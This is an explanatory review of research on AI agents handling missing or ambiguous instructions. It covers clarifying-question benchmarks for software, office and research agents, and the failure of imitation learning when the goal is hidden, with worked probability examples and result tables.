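The tasks come from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests agents on a variety of online tools. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents repair real software, and in TheAgentCompany, they do office work in a simulated company. In one office task, the agent has to calculate employees' pay from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, then put the results in a spreadsheet.

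A language model first marks each removable piece of information in the instructions. A piece may concern the goal (what to produce), a constraint (such as a threshold or a deadline), an input (such as which file to use) or the context (such as what a jargon term means). The model rates how badly the task would go without each piece and how easily an agent could guess it, and the pipeline favours pieces that are important and hard to guess. The pipeline then deletes one or two of them and fixes the grammar. With the goal deleted, the payroll instructions still name both files and the spreadsheet's columns, but no longer include the request to calculate earnings.

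Pu and colleagues determined which deletions mattered by running agents on each new version several times, rather than relying on the model's ratings. They classified a version as outcome-critical if the agents always failed, divergent if the results varied, and benign if the agents reliably succeeded anyway. They discarded versions that had become different but valid tasks. For example, an agent told to "find all users" instead of "find all users aged 18 to 34" has nothing to ask about. This left 285 versions.

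Finally, they gave the agents a way to ask a simulated user, a language model with access to the original instructions. These are the results for the 100 versions from MCP-Atlas. Success means that the agent completed the task in at least one of three attempts, and the last column gives the number of percentage points gained per question:

| | Success, full instructions | Success, details missing | Success, able to ask | Attempts with a question | Gain per question |
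|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

The gains per question look tiny because the researchers divided the total gain in percentage points by all the questions asked in 300 attempts. With 100 tasks, one percentage point is one task, so Opus 4.5 completed one more task for every six or seven questions, and GPT-5.2 completed one more for about every 15. Even an agent that asked one perfect question in every attempt could gain at most 0.33 points per question.

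The size of the drop partly reflects how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They made half of the MCP-Atlas versions outcome-critical, and a different mix would have given a different average. They also picked tasks that Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had each completed at least once, which guaranteed the scores of 100 per cent. The models would probably fail a few of these tasks if they tried the full instructions again, so missing information may not explain all of the remaining gap.

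On the outcome-critical versions from MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5's score rose from 14 per cent to 70 per cent when it could ask questions. On the divergent versions, its score rose only from 73 per cent to 77 per cent. It completed 90 per cent of the benign versions without asking anything. Questions therefore helped most where the agent had no other way to get the information, as the argument for asking predicts.

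On the 31 outcome-critical versions of tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 completed 72 per cent with full instructions, none when details were missing and it couldn't ask questions, and 71 per cent when it could. Sonnet 4.5 completed 96 per cent with full instructions, 45 per cent without the details, and 48 per cent when it could ask. Sonnet did better with full instructions, but it seldom asked questions, which were the only way to get the missing details. Across all the software tasks, it asked in 11 per cent of its attempts, compared with 81 per cent for GPT-5.2.

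Asking helped least in the simulated company. Average success across the models fell from 66 per cent to 30, and asking questions raised it only to 37. These tasks were the hardest, and agents often failed them even with full instructions.

Vague wording did more harm than missing details. In a test on the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash completed 30 per cent of the versions in which the pipeline had deleted a detail, but 19 per cent of those in which it had replaced one with something vague, such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent may notice when a detail is missing, but guess confidently when the wording is vague. People use phrases like "the file" and "that" all the time, so tests that delete details may make the problem look easier than it is.

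They also tested the objection that questions interrupt. They told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, that the user was busy but available, or that the user was an executive whom it should disturb only to prevent a factual failure. The gain here is in the average share of each task that Sonnet completed, on MCP-Atlas:

| What Sonnet 4.5 heard about the user | Questions | Gain in points |
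|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

The first 124 questions brought most of the benefit, while going from 186 to 266 added only 2.3 points. Sonnet also seemed somewhat able to identify which questions mattered. It asked roughly one question per attempt on outcome-critical tasks when the user was waiting, but only about one every five attempts on benign tasks when the user was an executive. A designer can therefore make an agent less intrusive by telling it that the user is busy, but the agent will also ask fewer useful questions.

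Two features of the experiment favour asking. Pu and colleagues told the agents that the task might be missing critical information, which real users seldom do, and the simulated user always had access to the original instructions.

### Looking before asking

An agent that can search its surroundings may not need to ask. If the woman says the tape is in the kitchen, the robot should look in the kitchen drawers before asking which drawer it is in. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied software agents in this position. A programmer's bug report often leaves out the location of the faulty code, but the agent has all the code and can find it.

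In one study, GPT-4o summarized each of 500 real fault reports briefly, leaving the summaries too vague to work from. Six models were then tested as agents in three conditions. In the full condition, the agent had the original report and the developers' discussion of it. In the hidden condition, it had only the summary. In the interaction condition, it had the summary and could question a simulated user who had the rest of the information. All six models did significantly better when they could ask questions than with the summary alone, but significantly worse than in the full condition.

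When it could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 reached about 80 per cent, DeepSeek-v2 reached 59 per cent, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent. Haiku did about as well as Sonnet 3.5 on this measure despite being weaker at programming, so using answers well seems to be partly a separate skill from writing code.

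The summaries were vaguer than most real reports, since even bad reports tend to contain error messages and scraps of code. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how much agents lose in practice. The prompt also required agents to ask questions. They almost never asked without that requirement, so the experiment shows what agents can do with questions rather than what they would do if left alone.

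In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents a mixture of full reports and summaries and let them choose whether to ask questions. With a neutral prompt that allowed questions, Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44 per cent of the summaries. When the prompt stressed that success depended on asking, Sonnet 4 failed to ask about only 18 per cent of the summaries and asked needlessly about 3 per cent of the full reports. The same prompt made Llama ask about nearly everything, including 93 per cent of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder, a programming model about as capable as Sonnet 4, never asked under any of the prompts.

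One response is to use separate agents to detect missing information and to write the code, as *Ask or Assume* (2026) does. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this arrangement solved 69.4 per cent of a similar set of vague software tasks, significantly more than a single agent did.

In *Ambig-SWE*, the two Sonnet models asked the best questions. They explored the code first, then asked only about what they couldn't find there, such as which behaviour was wrong. Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per task and Qwen six, but by one measure they learned nearly the same amount. DeepSeek asked straight away, often about details of the code that the user didn't know, and the user replied, "I don't have that information."

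The simulated user also knew which files needed changing. Sonnet 4 solved 67 per cent of the tasks when it asked which ones, and 61 per cent when it didn't. DeepSeek solved 13 per cent when it asked and 5 per cent when it didn't. The two groups contained different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it makes sense that a model that is bad at searching would depend more on being told where to look. As agents get better at searching, they should need to ask less about where things are, but they will still need to ask what the person wants if it isn't written down anywhere.

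Some missing details also matter more than others. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measured how different kinds of information affect success on software tasks and used the results to train agents to ask more productive questions.

### When the agent doesn't notice

An agent can't ask about a gap it hasn't noticed. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues studied this problem in deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a long report with citations.

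Wen and colleagues first collected questions that three junior researchers had put to such an agent over two weeks and then reworded because they didn't like the answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording added information. The most common addition was the question's scope, such as a period or a place, followed by a technical term and then a preference about the answer. They then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks and scored the resulting reports by how well they answered the original questions.

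They sorted the agents' responses into three groups. Some asked for clarification, some stated an assumption and carried on, and some showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The table gives the results for ResearchQA, one of the benchmarks, when the questions had lost every kind of detail:

| | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did not notice | Score, full question | Score, vague question |
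|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.84 | 0.33 |

All three agents lost at least 60 per cent of their score, and they usually gave no hint that anything was wrong. For the two agents that provided citations, the sources supported the claims about as often as before. One user asked about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question no longer mentioned tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. A reader could check every citation in such a report without discovering that it answered a different question.

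(Some of GPT-5.4's drop may come from the questions it asked. It held back its report in those cases, and nobody replied.)

In three of the four kinds of vague question, reports with a stated assumption lost more points than those in which the agent noticed nothing. This doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful because, as Wen and colleagues suggest, agents may miss a gap when the meaning is easy to guess and notice it when the question really is unclear. If so, the questions that prompted an assumption were the ones where asking would have helped most. Stating an assumption avoids interrupting the user and shows them what went wrong, but they can correct it only after the agent has spent a long time on the wrong report.

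Some details did not matter. DR Tulu still got full marks when the words "moderate-to-severe" were removed from a question about how methotrexate treats eczema, so asking the user about severity would have wasted their time.

Missing technical terms are a harder case, because the user may not know the term. In another example, Wen and colleagues replaced the name of a fungus that traps worms, *Duddingtonia flagrans*, with "a fungus", and DR Tulu's score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Asking "Which species?" would help a biologist who had carelessly left out the name, but not someone who had read about the fungus and forgotten what it was called. People can often recognise what they meant even when they can't name it, so the agent could instead search first and offer a few candidates with a short description of each, much as KnowNo shows the person the options it has kept.

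## Why policies trained on demonstrations fail when many goals are possible

A planning program generated every demonstration in HandMeThat. Wan and colleagues gave it the woman's subgoal and the position of every object, and it searched for a short series of actions, usually four or five, that would achieve the subgoal. A policy trained by behaviour cloning has to reproduce those actions from the description of the room, the record of what the woman has done and her instruction.

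Two episodes can therefore look the same to the policy even though the planner did different things in them. This partly explains why trained networks do badly in version 1, which has more than 300,000 possible goals: they blend the right answers to many goals into one that suits none of them. We can see why this explanation is only partly right by working out what a perfect copy of the planner would do.

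### What a perfect copy learns

Suppose 100 training episodes look identical to the policy. The planner fetched a knife in 40 of them, a bowl in 30 and a jar in 30. Training penalises the policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the planner's choice, so the penalty is large when that probability is low. A policy that gives the knife 98 per cent and the other objects 1 per cent each has an average penalty of 2.77. One that gives the three objects 40, 30 and 30 per cent has an average penalty of 1.09, the lowest possible.

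The same reasoning applies to any observation o. Let g be whatever the planner knows and the policy doesn't, such as the person's goal and subgoal. Among the episodes that look like o, a share P(g | o) have a particular g, and in those the planner takes action a with probability π_E(a | o, g). Adding up over every g gives the planner's overall frequency of taking a, and the policy with the lowest penalty matches it:

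π(a | o) = Σ P(g | o) × π_E(a | o, g)

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved this result in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* and called it "policy averaging". They use "imitation gap" to mean the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's.

The formula includes P(g | o), the probability of each goal given the evidence, which CLIPS calculates with Bayes' rule. A perfect clone would therefore have learned from examples how to infer goals, without a list of goals or a model of how people plan.

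### What a hidden goal costs

If the robot has one chance to fetch an object, it should choose the one with the highest probability under the averaged policy. In the example, it brings the knife and is right 40 per cent of the time. A perfect clone that takes its most likely action does as well as anyone could with the same evidence, although the hidden goal still limits how often it succeeds.

Tasks with several steps are harder because the robot has to stick to one interpretation. Suppose a book, a coat and a remote control are on the sofa, and the woman says, "Put it over there." There is a 0.4 probability that she wants the book in the box, a 0.3 probability that she wants the coat on its hook, and a 0.3 probability that she wants the remote on the shelf. The robot must choose what to pick up and then where to put it.

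| Robot's rule | Calculation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest goal | 0.4 | 40% |
| Draw one goal at random, using these probabilities, and keep it | 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² | 34% |
| Draw a goal again at each of the two steps | 0.4³ + 0.3³ + 0.3³ | about 12% |

A robot that draws a new goal at each step may pick up the coat and put it in the box. It can avoid this mistake by considering what it is holding, because the planner never put a coat in the box. Its success rate then rises to 34 per cent.

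Taking the most likely action at every step can also go wrong. Suppose the knife is in the sink, and the bowl and the jar are on the table. The policy gives "go to the table" a probability of 0.6 because two of the three goals require it. Once there, the robot has to guess between the bowl and the jar, so it succeeds only 30 per cent of the time. Going for the knife would have succeeded 40 per cent of the time.

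### How the trained networks did

Wan and colleagues trained their Seq2Seq network by behaviour cloning. These are its success rates in per cent without any extra information:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, full view | 22.4 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Version 1, partial view | 25.5 | 10.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Version 2, full view | 30.4 | 28.8 | 12.8 | 14.8 |
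| Version 2, partial view | 30.4 | 31.2 | 16.4 | 12.0 |

Level 1 instructions are unambiguous, yet Seq2Seq failed more than two thirds of them in every setting. With a full view, the network also had a description of where everything was. According to *RAIL* (2026), a student can match its teacher exactly if, given what the student observes, the teacher's extra information makes no difference to what the teacher does. Level 1 with a full view nearly meets this condition, because the instruction already describes everything the woman would accept. A perfect clone of the planner should therefore succeed nearly every time, as people did. Seq2Seq's failures at this level must come mostly from learning the planner's behaviour badly.

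One likely reason is a shortage of examples. Version 1 has 8,000 training episodes, so fewer than 3 per cent of its possible goals can appear in training. The network has to generalise to the rest from related cases.

With so few examples, irrelevant details can look important. Wan and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to go straight from observations to actions may pick up such "spurious contexts". Suppose that in ten similar episodes, the woman wants a knife in five and a bowl in the other five. If an irrelevant fact, such as whether the chair is dusty, is true in half of all rooms, it has a 1 in 512 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. If the description contains 1,000 such facts, about two will do so. The network could then learn to treat a dusty chair as a sign that she wants a knife. With 100 episodes, such a coincidence would be practically impossible.

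Small errors also add up. If fetching an object takes four steps, and the network gets each one right 74 per cent of the time, it will complete the whole task only 30 per cent of the time. Even an error that doesn't end the task may put the network in a situation the planner never reached, where it has no example to follow.

The network didn't benefit from seeing more of the room. In version 1, a full view raised people's success at Level 1 from 76 to 92 per cent, while Seq2Seq's fell from 25.5 to 22.4. With about 250 test episodes per level, the network's three-point fall could be chance. Wan and colleagues suspect that the network was too small, since the full-view version had to use part of its capacity to process the longer description. Searching for objects can't have been the network's main problem, because removing the need to search didn't help.

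### Comparing the levels and versions

Some of the drop from Level 1 to Level 3 in version 1 may come from the mix of requests rather than from ambiguity. In Wan and colleagues' breakdown, requests to bring something make up 68 per cent of the test episodes at Level 1, 40 per cent at Level 2, 33 per cent at Level 3 and 47 per cent at Level 4. Most of the others ask the robot to move something, which requires getting both the object and the destination right. Seq2Seq's success rates with a full view follow the same pattern, falling from Level 1 to Level 3 and recovering slightly at Level 4.

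In version 2, where every request is to bring something, Seq2Seq did about as well at Level 2 as at Level 1. But Level 2 has 70,583 training episodes, compared with 3,620 for Level 1, and many of its goals are relatively simple. Wan and colleagues examined the network's output and found that it did well on a small number of goals, so its average depended on how often those goals came up. Its similar performance at the two levels therefore doesn't mean that it had learned to infer goals.

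Version 2 brought large gains, but its designers changed several things at once. They provided about 13 times as many training episodes, kept only the simpler goal templates and made the woman's next step more predictable. With a full view, success at Level 2 rose from 6.8 to 28.8 per cent, and any of these changes could have contributed. Level 1 had no ambiguity to remove, so less ambiguity can't explain its rise from 22.4 to 30.4 per cent. Training the same network on version 2 with only 120 episodes per template would show how much of the gain came from extra data.

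Seq2Seq learned only part of what can be learned from the data, since the later system by Wan, Wu and colleagues trained on episodes from the same generator and beat people at Levels 3 and 4.

### Reinforcement learning and rare rewards

A network that learns from its own attempts doesn't have to copy an expert who knows more than it does. Wan and colleagues tested one such network, DRRN, a reinforcement learner that estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring. It succeeded in at most 0.1 per cent of episodes at every level in both versions, about the same as choosing actions at random.

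The robot has 15 to 30 valid actions at each step and gets a reward only when it completes the task. If the task takes four particular actions in a row, a robot choosing at random has between a 1 in 810,000 and a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting them right on one try. It can take up to 40 actions, which improves the odds, but nearly all of its early attempts bring no reward, so it learns nothing from them.

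Rare rewards aren't the only problem. Wan and colleagues trained a version of DRRN on the planner's successful demonstrations. It learned to credit success to whatever action came last, such as putting something down, so it would pick up an object and immediately put it down again. They also gave DRRN extra rewards for following the planner, 10 for the first correct action, 20 for the second and so on. It often got the first action or two right but never completed a task.

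### When the expert never needs to find out

Averaging does more damage when an expert who knows the answer would never take the action that is best for someone who doesn't. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a game called Poisoned Doors. In a version with four doors, the first hides a reward of 1 but opens only with a code, which the agent has to learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and the other two a loss of 2, and the good door changes from game to game.

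An expert who knows which door is good always opens it. A clone that doesn't know chooses among those three doors at random, for an average of (2 − 2 − 2) / 3 = −0.67. It would do better to learn the code and collect 1 every time, but the expert never used the code, so no number of demonstrations will teach the clone to use it. Choosing the most likely action doesn't help either, because the three doors are equally likely and each averages −0.67.

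In their experiments, imitation alone scored −0.59 on this game, reinforcement learning alone scored 0, and their method, ADVISOR, scored 1. ADVISOR trains an extra network only to copy the teacher. The student copies the teacher where this network can predict the teacher's action from what the student sees, and learns mainly from reward elsewhere.

HandMeThat's one-guess tasks are more forgiving than this game because every wrong object counts the same. But a household robot may also need to ask questions and search. A planner that already knows the woman wants the tape, and which cupboard holds it, has no reason to ask whether she meant the pen or to look in another cupboard. A robot could copy this planner perfectly without learning to ask or search. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) combines the demonstrations with prior assumptions about how much to penalize exploring,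 so that the agent can explore even though the expert never did.

In a second example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, with its target at one end, and can see only a short distance. The expert knows which end to head for. A sensible agent without this knowledge would pick a direction, keep going until it could see the end, and turn back if the target wasn't there. Because the expert went each way equally often, the clone goes left or right with equal probability at every step and can't keep to one plan.

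Suppose each end is ten squares away and the agent can see one square ahead. The sensible agent sees an end after nine steps. The clone chooses each step without regard to the one before, so it wanders at random and takes 81 steps on average, because the expected time for such a walk grows with the square of the distance.

To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers trained agents in a two-dimensional version of the task, varying how far the teacher and student could see. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher saw only as far as they did. They did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther, though the largest gaps didn't always produce the worst students.

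Giving the expert less information might therefore produce a better student. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) describes this trade-off for language-model agents, where an expert with more hidden information does the task better but makes decisions that are harder to reproduce.

### Mistaking a guess for evidence

An agent that remembers its earlier actions can avoid wandering back and forth, but it can also mistake its own guesses for evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns that whichever box someone opens will contain the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although half the time it finds the frog.

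The model has treated its own guess as if it came from someone who knew the answer. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. An agent should learn from the results of its actions, but its choice of action gives it no new information about the person's goal. They point out that the problem is smaller when the observations already reveal the hidden fact. If a robot has seen enough to be sure the woman wants books, treating its own actions as evidence will change its belief very little.

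Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied what happens when the agent gets feedback and can try again. In their simplest task, an agent repeatedly chooses among five options, one of which is right throughout the episode. After each choice, it gets a signal that says whether it was right, but the signal is sometimes wrong. The clone's probability for hidden answer c is proportional to

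P(c) × Π [π_E(aᵢ | c) × P(signalᵢ | aᵢ, c)]

where aᵢ is its i-th choice and Π means multiplying over all its choices so far. The correct calculation leaves out π_E(aᵢ | c), the probability that the expert would have made that choice, because the expert didn't make it.

Suppose the expert chooses the right option 95 per cent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other four, and the signal is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The agent tries option 1 at random and gets a negative signal. The correct probability that option 1 is right falls from 20 per cent to about 10. But the clone treats the choice as an expert's, and an expert would rarely choose option 1 by mistake, so it puts the probability at 89 per cent. It therefore tends to choose option 1 again, which raises its estimate further.

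In some experiments, the cloned policy repeated its first choice for 2,000 steps and was right in only one episode in five. In others, it matched the expert. A small change in the error rates could determine which of these happened. Researchers have seen similar repetition in driving systems that keep braking or accelerating because they were doing so a moment earlier.

Swamy and colleagues recommend training the agent on situations that its own actions lead to. One algorithm that does this, DAgger, lets the agent act and asks the expert what it would have done at each point. In a simulated running task with a hidden target speed, giving a behaviour-cloning agent its last five steps made it perform worse, while DAgger agents coped well with the extra history. The theoretical guarantee holds only if the agent can eventually identify the hidden fact and recover from its early mistakes.

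This problem may have affected Seq2Seq's results in HandMeThat. The network was allowed 40 actions, but its successful episodes took only about four on average. Delivering a wrong object and then the right one would take roughly twice as many, so it can rarely have succeeded on a second try. But a simpler possible explanation is that the planner's demonstrations end when it delivers the right object, so the network had no examples of what to do after a mistake. DAgger could supply such examples, because the planner can work out what to do from any point in an episode.

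### Predicting the goal and planning with it

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that did learn from the effects of its own actions. It helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint of the house, and they give the assistant no instructions, so it has to infer the design from what they build.

The building area is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each location can hold one of ten block types, including air. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier assistance games. The person and the assistant share a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and a penalty of 1 for each incorrect one.

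AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which type of block belongs at each location, because no program could go through 10⁴⁰⁰ designs one at a time, as CLIPS does with its short list of goals. These predictions are enough to value a single placement, because the total reward is the sum of the rewards at each location. If a block is right with probability p, placing it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only when p is above one half. An assistant that isn't sure about a window can therefore leave it alone and dig out the foundations.

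The network also predicts what the person will do next. During training, a search program uses both sets of predictions to try out sequences of actions, including the person's likely responses. The network learns to choose the actions that the search favours, and it improves its predictions by comparing them with the actual blueprint and the person's moves. The method extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with search.

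Laidlaw and colleagues first compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that has no separate goal prediction or search. A simulated person working alone completed 71 per cent of the house with 200 building actions. The best PPO assistant built 7 per cent of the house and reduced the person's actions to 191. PPO learned to build almost nothing because most of an assistant's placements are wrong early in training. AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the person's actions to 158.

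Goal prediction alone didn't solve this problem. When Laidlaw and colleagues also trained the best PPO assistant to predict the blueprint, the share it built fell from 7 to 3 per cent. AssistanceZero's advantage probably came from using its predictions to plan. Turning off its search after training made no difference, so the network had already learned what it needed from the search. Without the network's memory of earlier events, the assistant contributed nothing useful.

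They then compared AssistanceZero with imitation. For this, they had a simulated person build 10,000 houses from blueprints, removed the blueprints from the records and trained a network to predict the person's actions. This created the same mismatch as in HandMeThat. They fine-tuned a copy of that network on nine episodes in which a skilled player had helped someone build. The results below are with a more capable simulated person than in the PPO comparison:

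| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation of builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of builders, then of a helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The imitation gap can't explain all of this difference, because the skilled helper couldn't see the blueprint either and so had the same information as the assistant. But nine helping episodes are very little data, even though the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings to get the most out of them. AssistanceZero practised far more, in simulation, and received a reward for every block based on the blueprint. The comparison shows that the whole method works much better than imitation with this amount of data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of predicting the goal.

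Sixteen people also built houses alone, with each of the two trained assistants, and with a skilled human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned imitator and 4.0 for the human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. A clone that treated its own placements as evidence of the design would have been slower to correct the mistake.

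The simulated person had to behave realistically for this to work. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with simulated people who built as efficiently as possible, and these assistants did worst when paired with other simulated people. After three minutes, real people had completed 25 per cent of a house, while the efficient simulations had completed about 80 per cent.

They had also simulated people by behaviour cloning, using 18 recorded episodes. This clone could see the blueprint, as the people could, so the goal was not hidden from it. It still completed only 71 per cent of the house in 20 minutes, apparently because small errors accumulated. Real people completed 95 per cent in the same time. When they combined the clone with a search that used the blueprint to plan ahead, it completed 91 per cent.

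## What changed in HandMeThat when the agent was told the goal or subgoal

In their oracle experiment, Wan and colleagues trained Seq2Seq again with the woman's true goal added as a logical formula, and a third time with her true subgoal added instead. Each network received the same kind of formula in testing as in training. These are the success rates in per cent:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
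|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, full view, no help | 22.4 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| with the goal | 17.9 | 10.4 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| with the subgoal | 25.9 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 15.3 |
| Version 1, partial view, no help | 25.5 | 10.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| with the goal | 21.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| with the subgoal | 22.0 | 15.7 | 11.4 | 13.4 |
| Version 2, full view, no help | 30.4 | 28.8 | 12.8 | 14.8 |
| with the goal | 26.0 | 34.8 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
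| with the subgoal | 69.1 | 67.2 | 30.4 | 31.6 |
| Version 2, partial view, no help | 30.4 | 31.2 | 16.4 | 12.0 |
| with the goal | 29.8 | 31.6 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| with the subgoal | 29.8 | 40.0 | 28.0 | 28.4 |

A difference of three or four percentage points may be due to chance. Version 1 has about 250 test episodes per level, so one percentage point is two or three episodes. The version 2 figures for Levels 2 to 4 are all multiples of 0.4, which suggests that those levels also have 250 episodes each.

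Wan and colleagues also give error margins for version 1, based on three runs. Most are below one point, but they measure only how much the runs differed, not how much the results might change with other test episodes. In 7 of the 24 results, all three runs succeeded in exactly the same number of episodes, which would be surprising if each run had trained a new network. In version 2, the network with the goal has identical results at Levels 3 and 4 in both settings, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

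### A goal leaves many possible next steps

Telling the agent the subgoal produced a higher success rate than telling it the goal in 15 of the 16 comparisons, and the same rate in the other. One reason is that a goal is compatible with many requests. For example, HandMeThat has a template for collecting misplaced items, which might require every sandal, bracelet and book to be on the table. If two sandals, a bracelet and two books are still elsewhere, knowing the goal narrows the person's likely request to those five objects out of more than 200, while knowing the subgoal, that she wants to be handed the book from the sofa, narrows it to one.

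At Level 2, the goal and an instruction such as "that from the sofa" are together enough to identify what the human would accept. Yet in version 2 with a full view, the network succeeded in 34.8 per cent of Level 2 episodes when told the goal and 67.2 per cent when told the subgoal. Missing information can't explain this gap. When told the goal, the network still had to work out which parts of it were unfinished, which objects would help, and which of those fitted the instruction, and it evidently often failed to combine these facts.

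At Levels 3 and 4, the goal and the human's literal words don't settle what she wants. Telling the agent the goal still added about 12 points at Level 3 and 10 at Level 4 in version 2 with a full view. In version 1, it added only about 3 at each level. Version 2 has fewer templates and far more training episodes per template, so the network had a better chance to learn what the formulas meant.

### Where the goal did not help

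At Level 1, success fell when the network received the goal, by about 4.5 points in three of the four settings and 0.6 in the other. Each drop is small enough to be chance, and the settings aren't fully independent, but a real effect would be easy to explain. When the woman asks clearly for the book from the sofa, the robot doesn't need the goal, and a formula that also mentions sandals and bracelets gives the network two more things it could fetch by mistake. The formula also takes up some of the capacity of a network that Wan and colleagues already suspected was too small.

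Wan and colleagues report that the extra information significantly improved all the results except those at Level 1, which is a fair description of the subgoal's effect but not the goal's. The subgoal raised success at Levels 2, 3 and 4 in every setting. In version 1 with a partial view, the goal reduced success at Level 2 from 10.4 to 8.2 per cent, or five or six fewer successes in 249 episodes, and added only 0.2 points at Level 4. In version 2 with a partial view, it raised success at Level 2 from 31.2 to 31.6 per cent, or one more success in 250 episodes.

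The partial view may explain why the goal was less useful in these cases. A robot that sees the whole room can compare the goal with the objects' positions to find out what remains to be done. With a partial view, it sees only the objects at its own location, so it has to work this out from the record of the woman's actions.

### What the subgoal left unsolved

Even with the subgoal, the network failed in at least 84 per cent of the ambiguous episodes in version 1, so not knowing what the human wanted was only part of its difficulty. When it had both the subgoal and a full view, the network had everything the planner used, and a perfect copy of the planner would have succeeded nearly every time.

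The mix of requests gives a rough way to check how much ambiguity remained. Suppose the network succeeds only when the woman asks it to bring something, and never when she asks it to move an object elsewhere or change its state. Requests to bring something make up 68 per cent of the Level 1 test episodes, so an overall success rate of 25.9 per cent means that it completes 38 per cent of them. If ambiguity made no difference, it would also complete 38 per cent of such requests at Level 2, where they make up 40 per cent of the episodes. Its overall success rate would then be about 15 per cent. The table compares predictions like this with the actual results for version 1 with a full view:

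| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, predicted | 13.2 | 10.7 | 15.6 |
| No help, actual | 6.8 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| With the subgoal, predicted | 15.3 | 12.4 | 18.0 |
| With the subgoal, actual | 13.2 | 14.0 | 15.3 |

Without help, the network did about half as well as predicted at Level 2 and little more than a third as well at Levels 3 and 4. With the subgoal, it came within three points of the prediction at every level. We would expect this if the subgoal removed most of the ambiguity but left the problems that the network also had with clear instructions. Because Wan and colleagues don't break down the network's successes by type of request, the calculation assumes that it succeeds only at bringing things, which is surely too strict.

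### A large gain where nothing was ambiguous

The largest gain in the experiment came from telling the agent the subgoal at Level 1, where this should have made no difference because the woman's instruction already described everything she would accept. In version 2 with a full view, successes rose from 55 to 125 out of 181.

The network was apparently bad at reading her instructions. It received her sentence in the same text as the record of her actions, so it had to pick out a few important words at the end of a long list of things she had already done. The formula stated the request separately, in a fixed form. (Wan and colleagues don't say where in the input they put it.)

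The formula may also have been more informative than the sentence, even at Level 1, where her words and the subgoal pick out the same objects but can describe them differently. If the only thing in the sink is a knife, "that from the sink" is clear, but a formula for the subgoal might also specify that the object is a knife. The extra word could make it easier for the network to find the right entry in the room's description.

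At Level 1, the subgoal didn't help the network when it had only a partial view. Its success rate fell from 30.4 to 29.8 per cent, a difference of one episode. If the network's only problem had been misunderstanding the instruction, replacing the instruction with a subgoal formula should have helped here too. The formula seems to have helped mainly when the network could look up the object's location.

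The network also had no examples of searching to learn from, because the planner always knew where everything was. In version 2, the network's successful Level 1 episodes took about four moves with either a full or a partial view. People averaged 4.1 moves with a full view and 7.8 with a partial one, where they looked around until they found the object. The network probably succeeded only when its first guess about the location was right or when the instruction gave the location.

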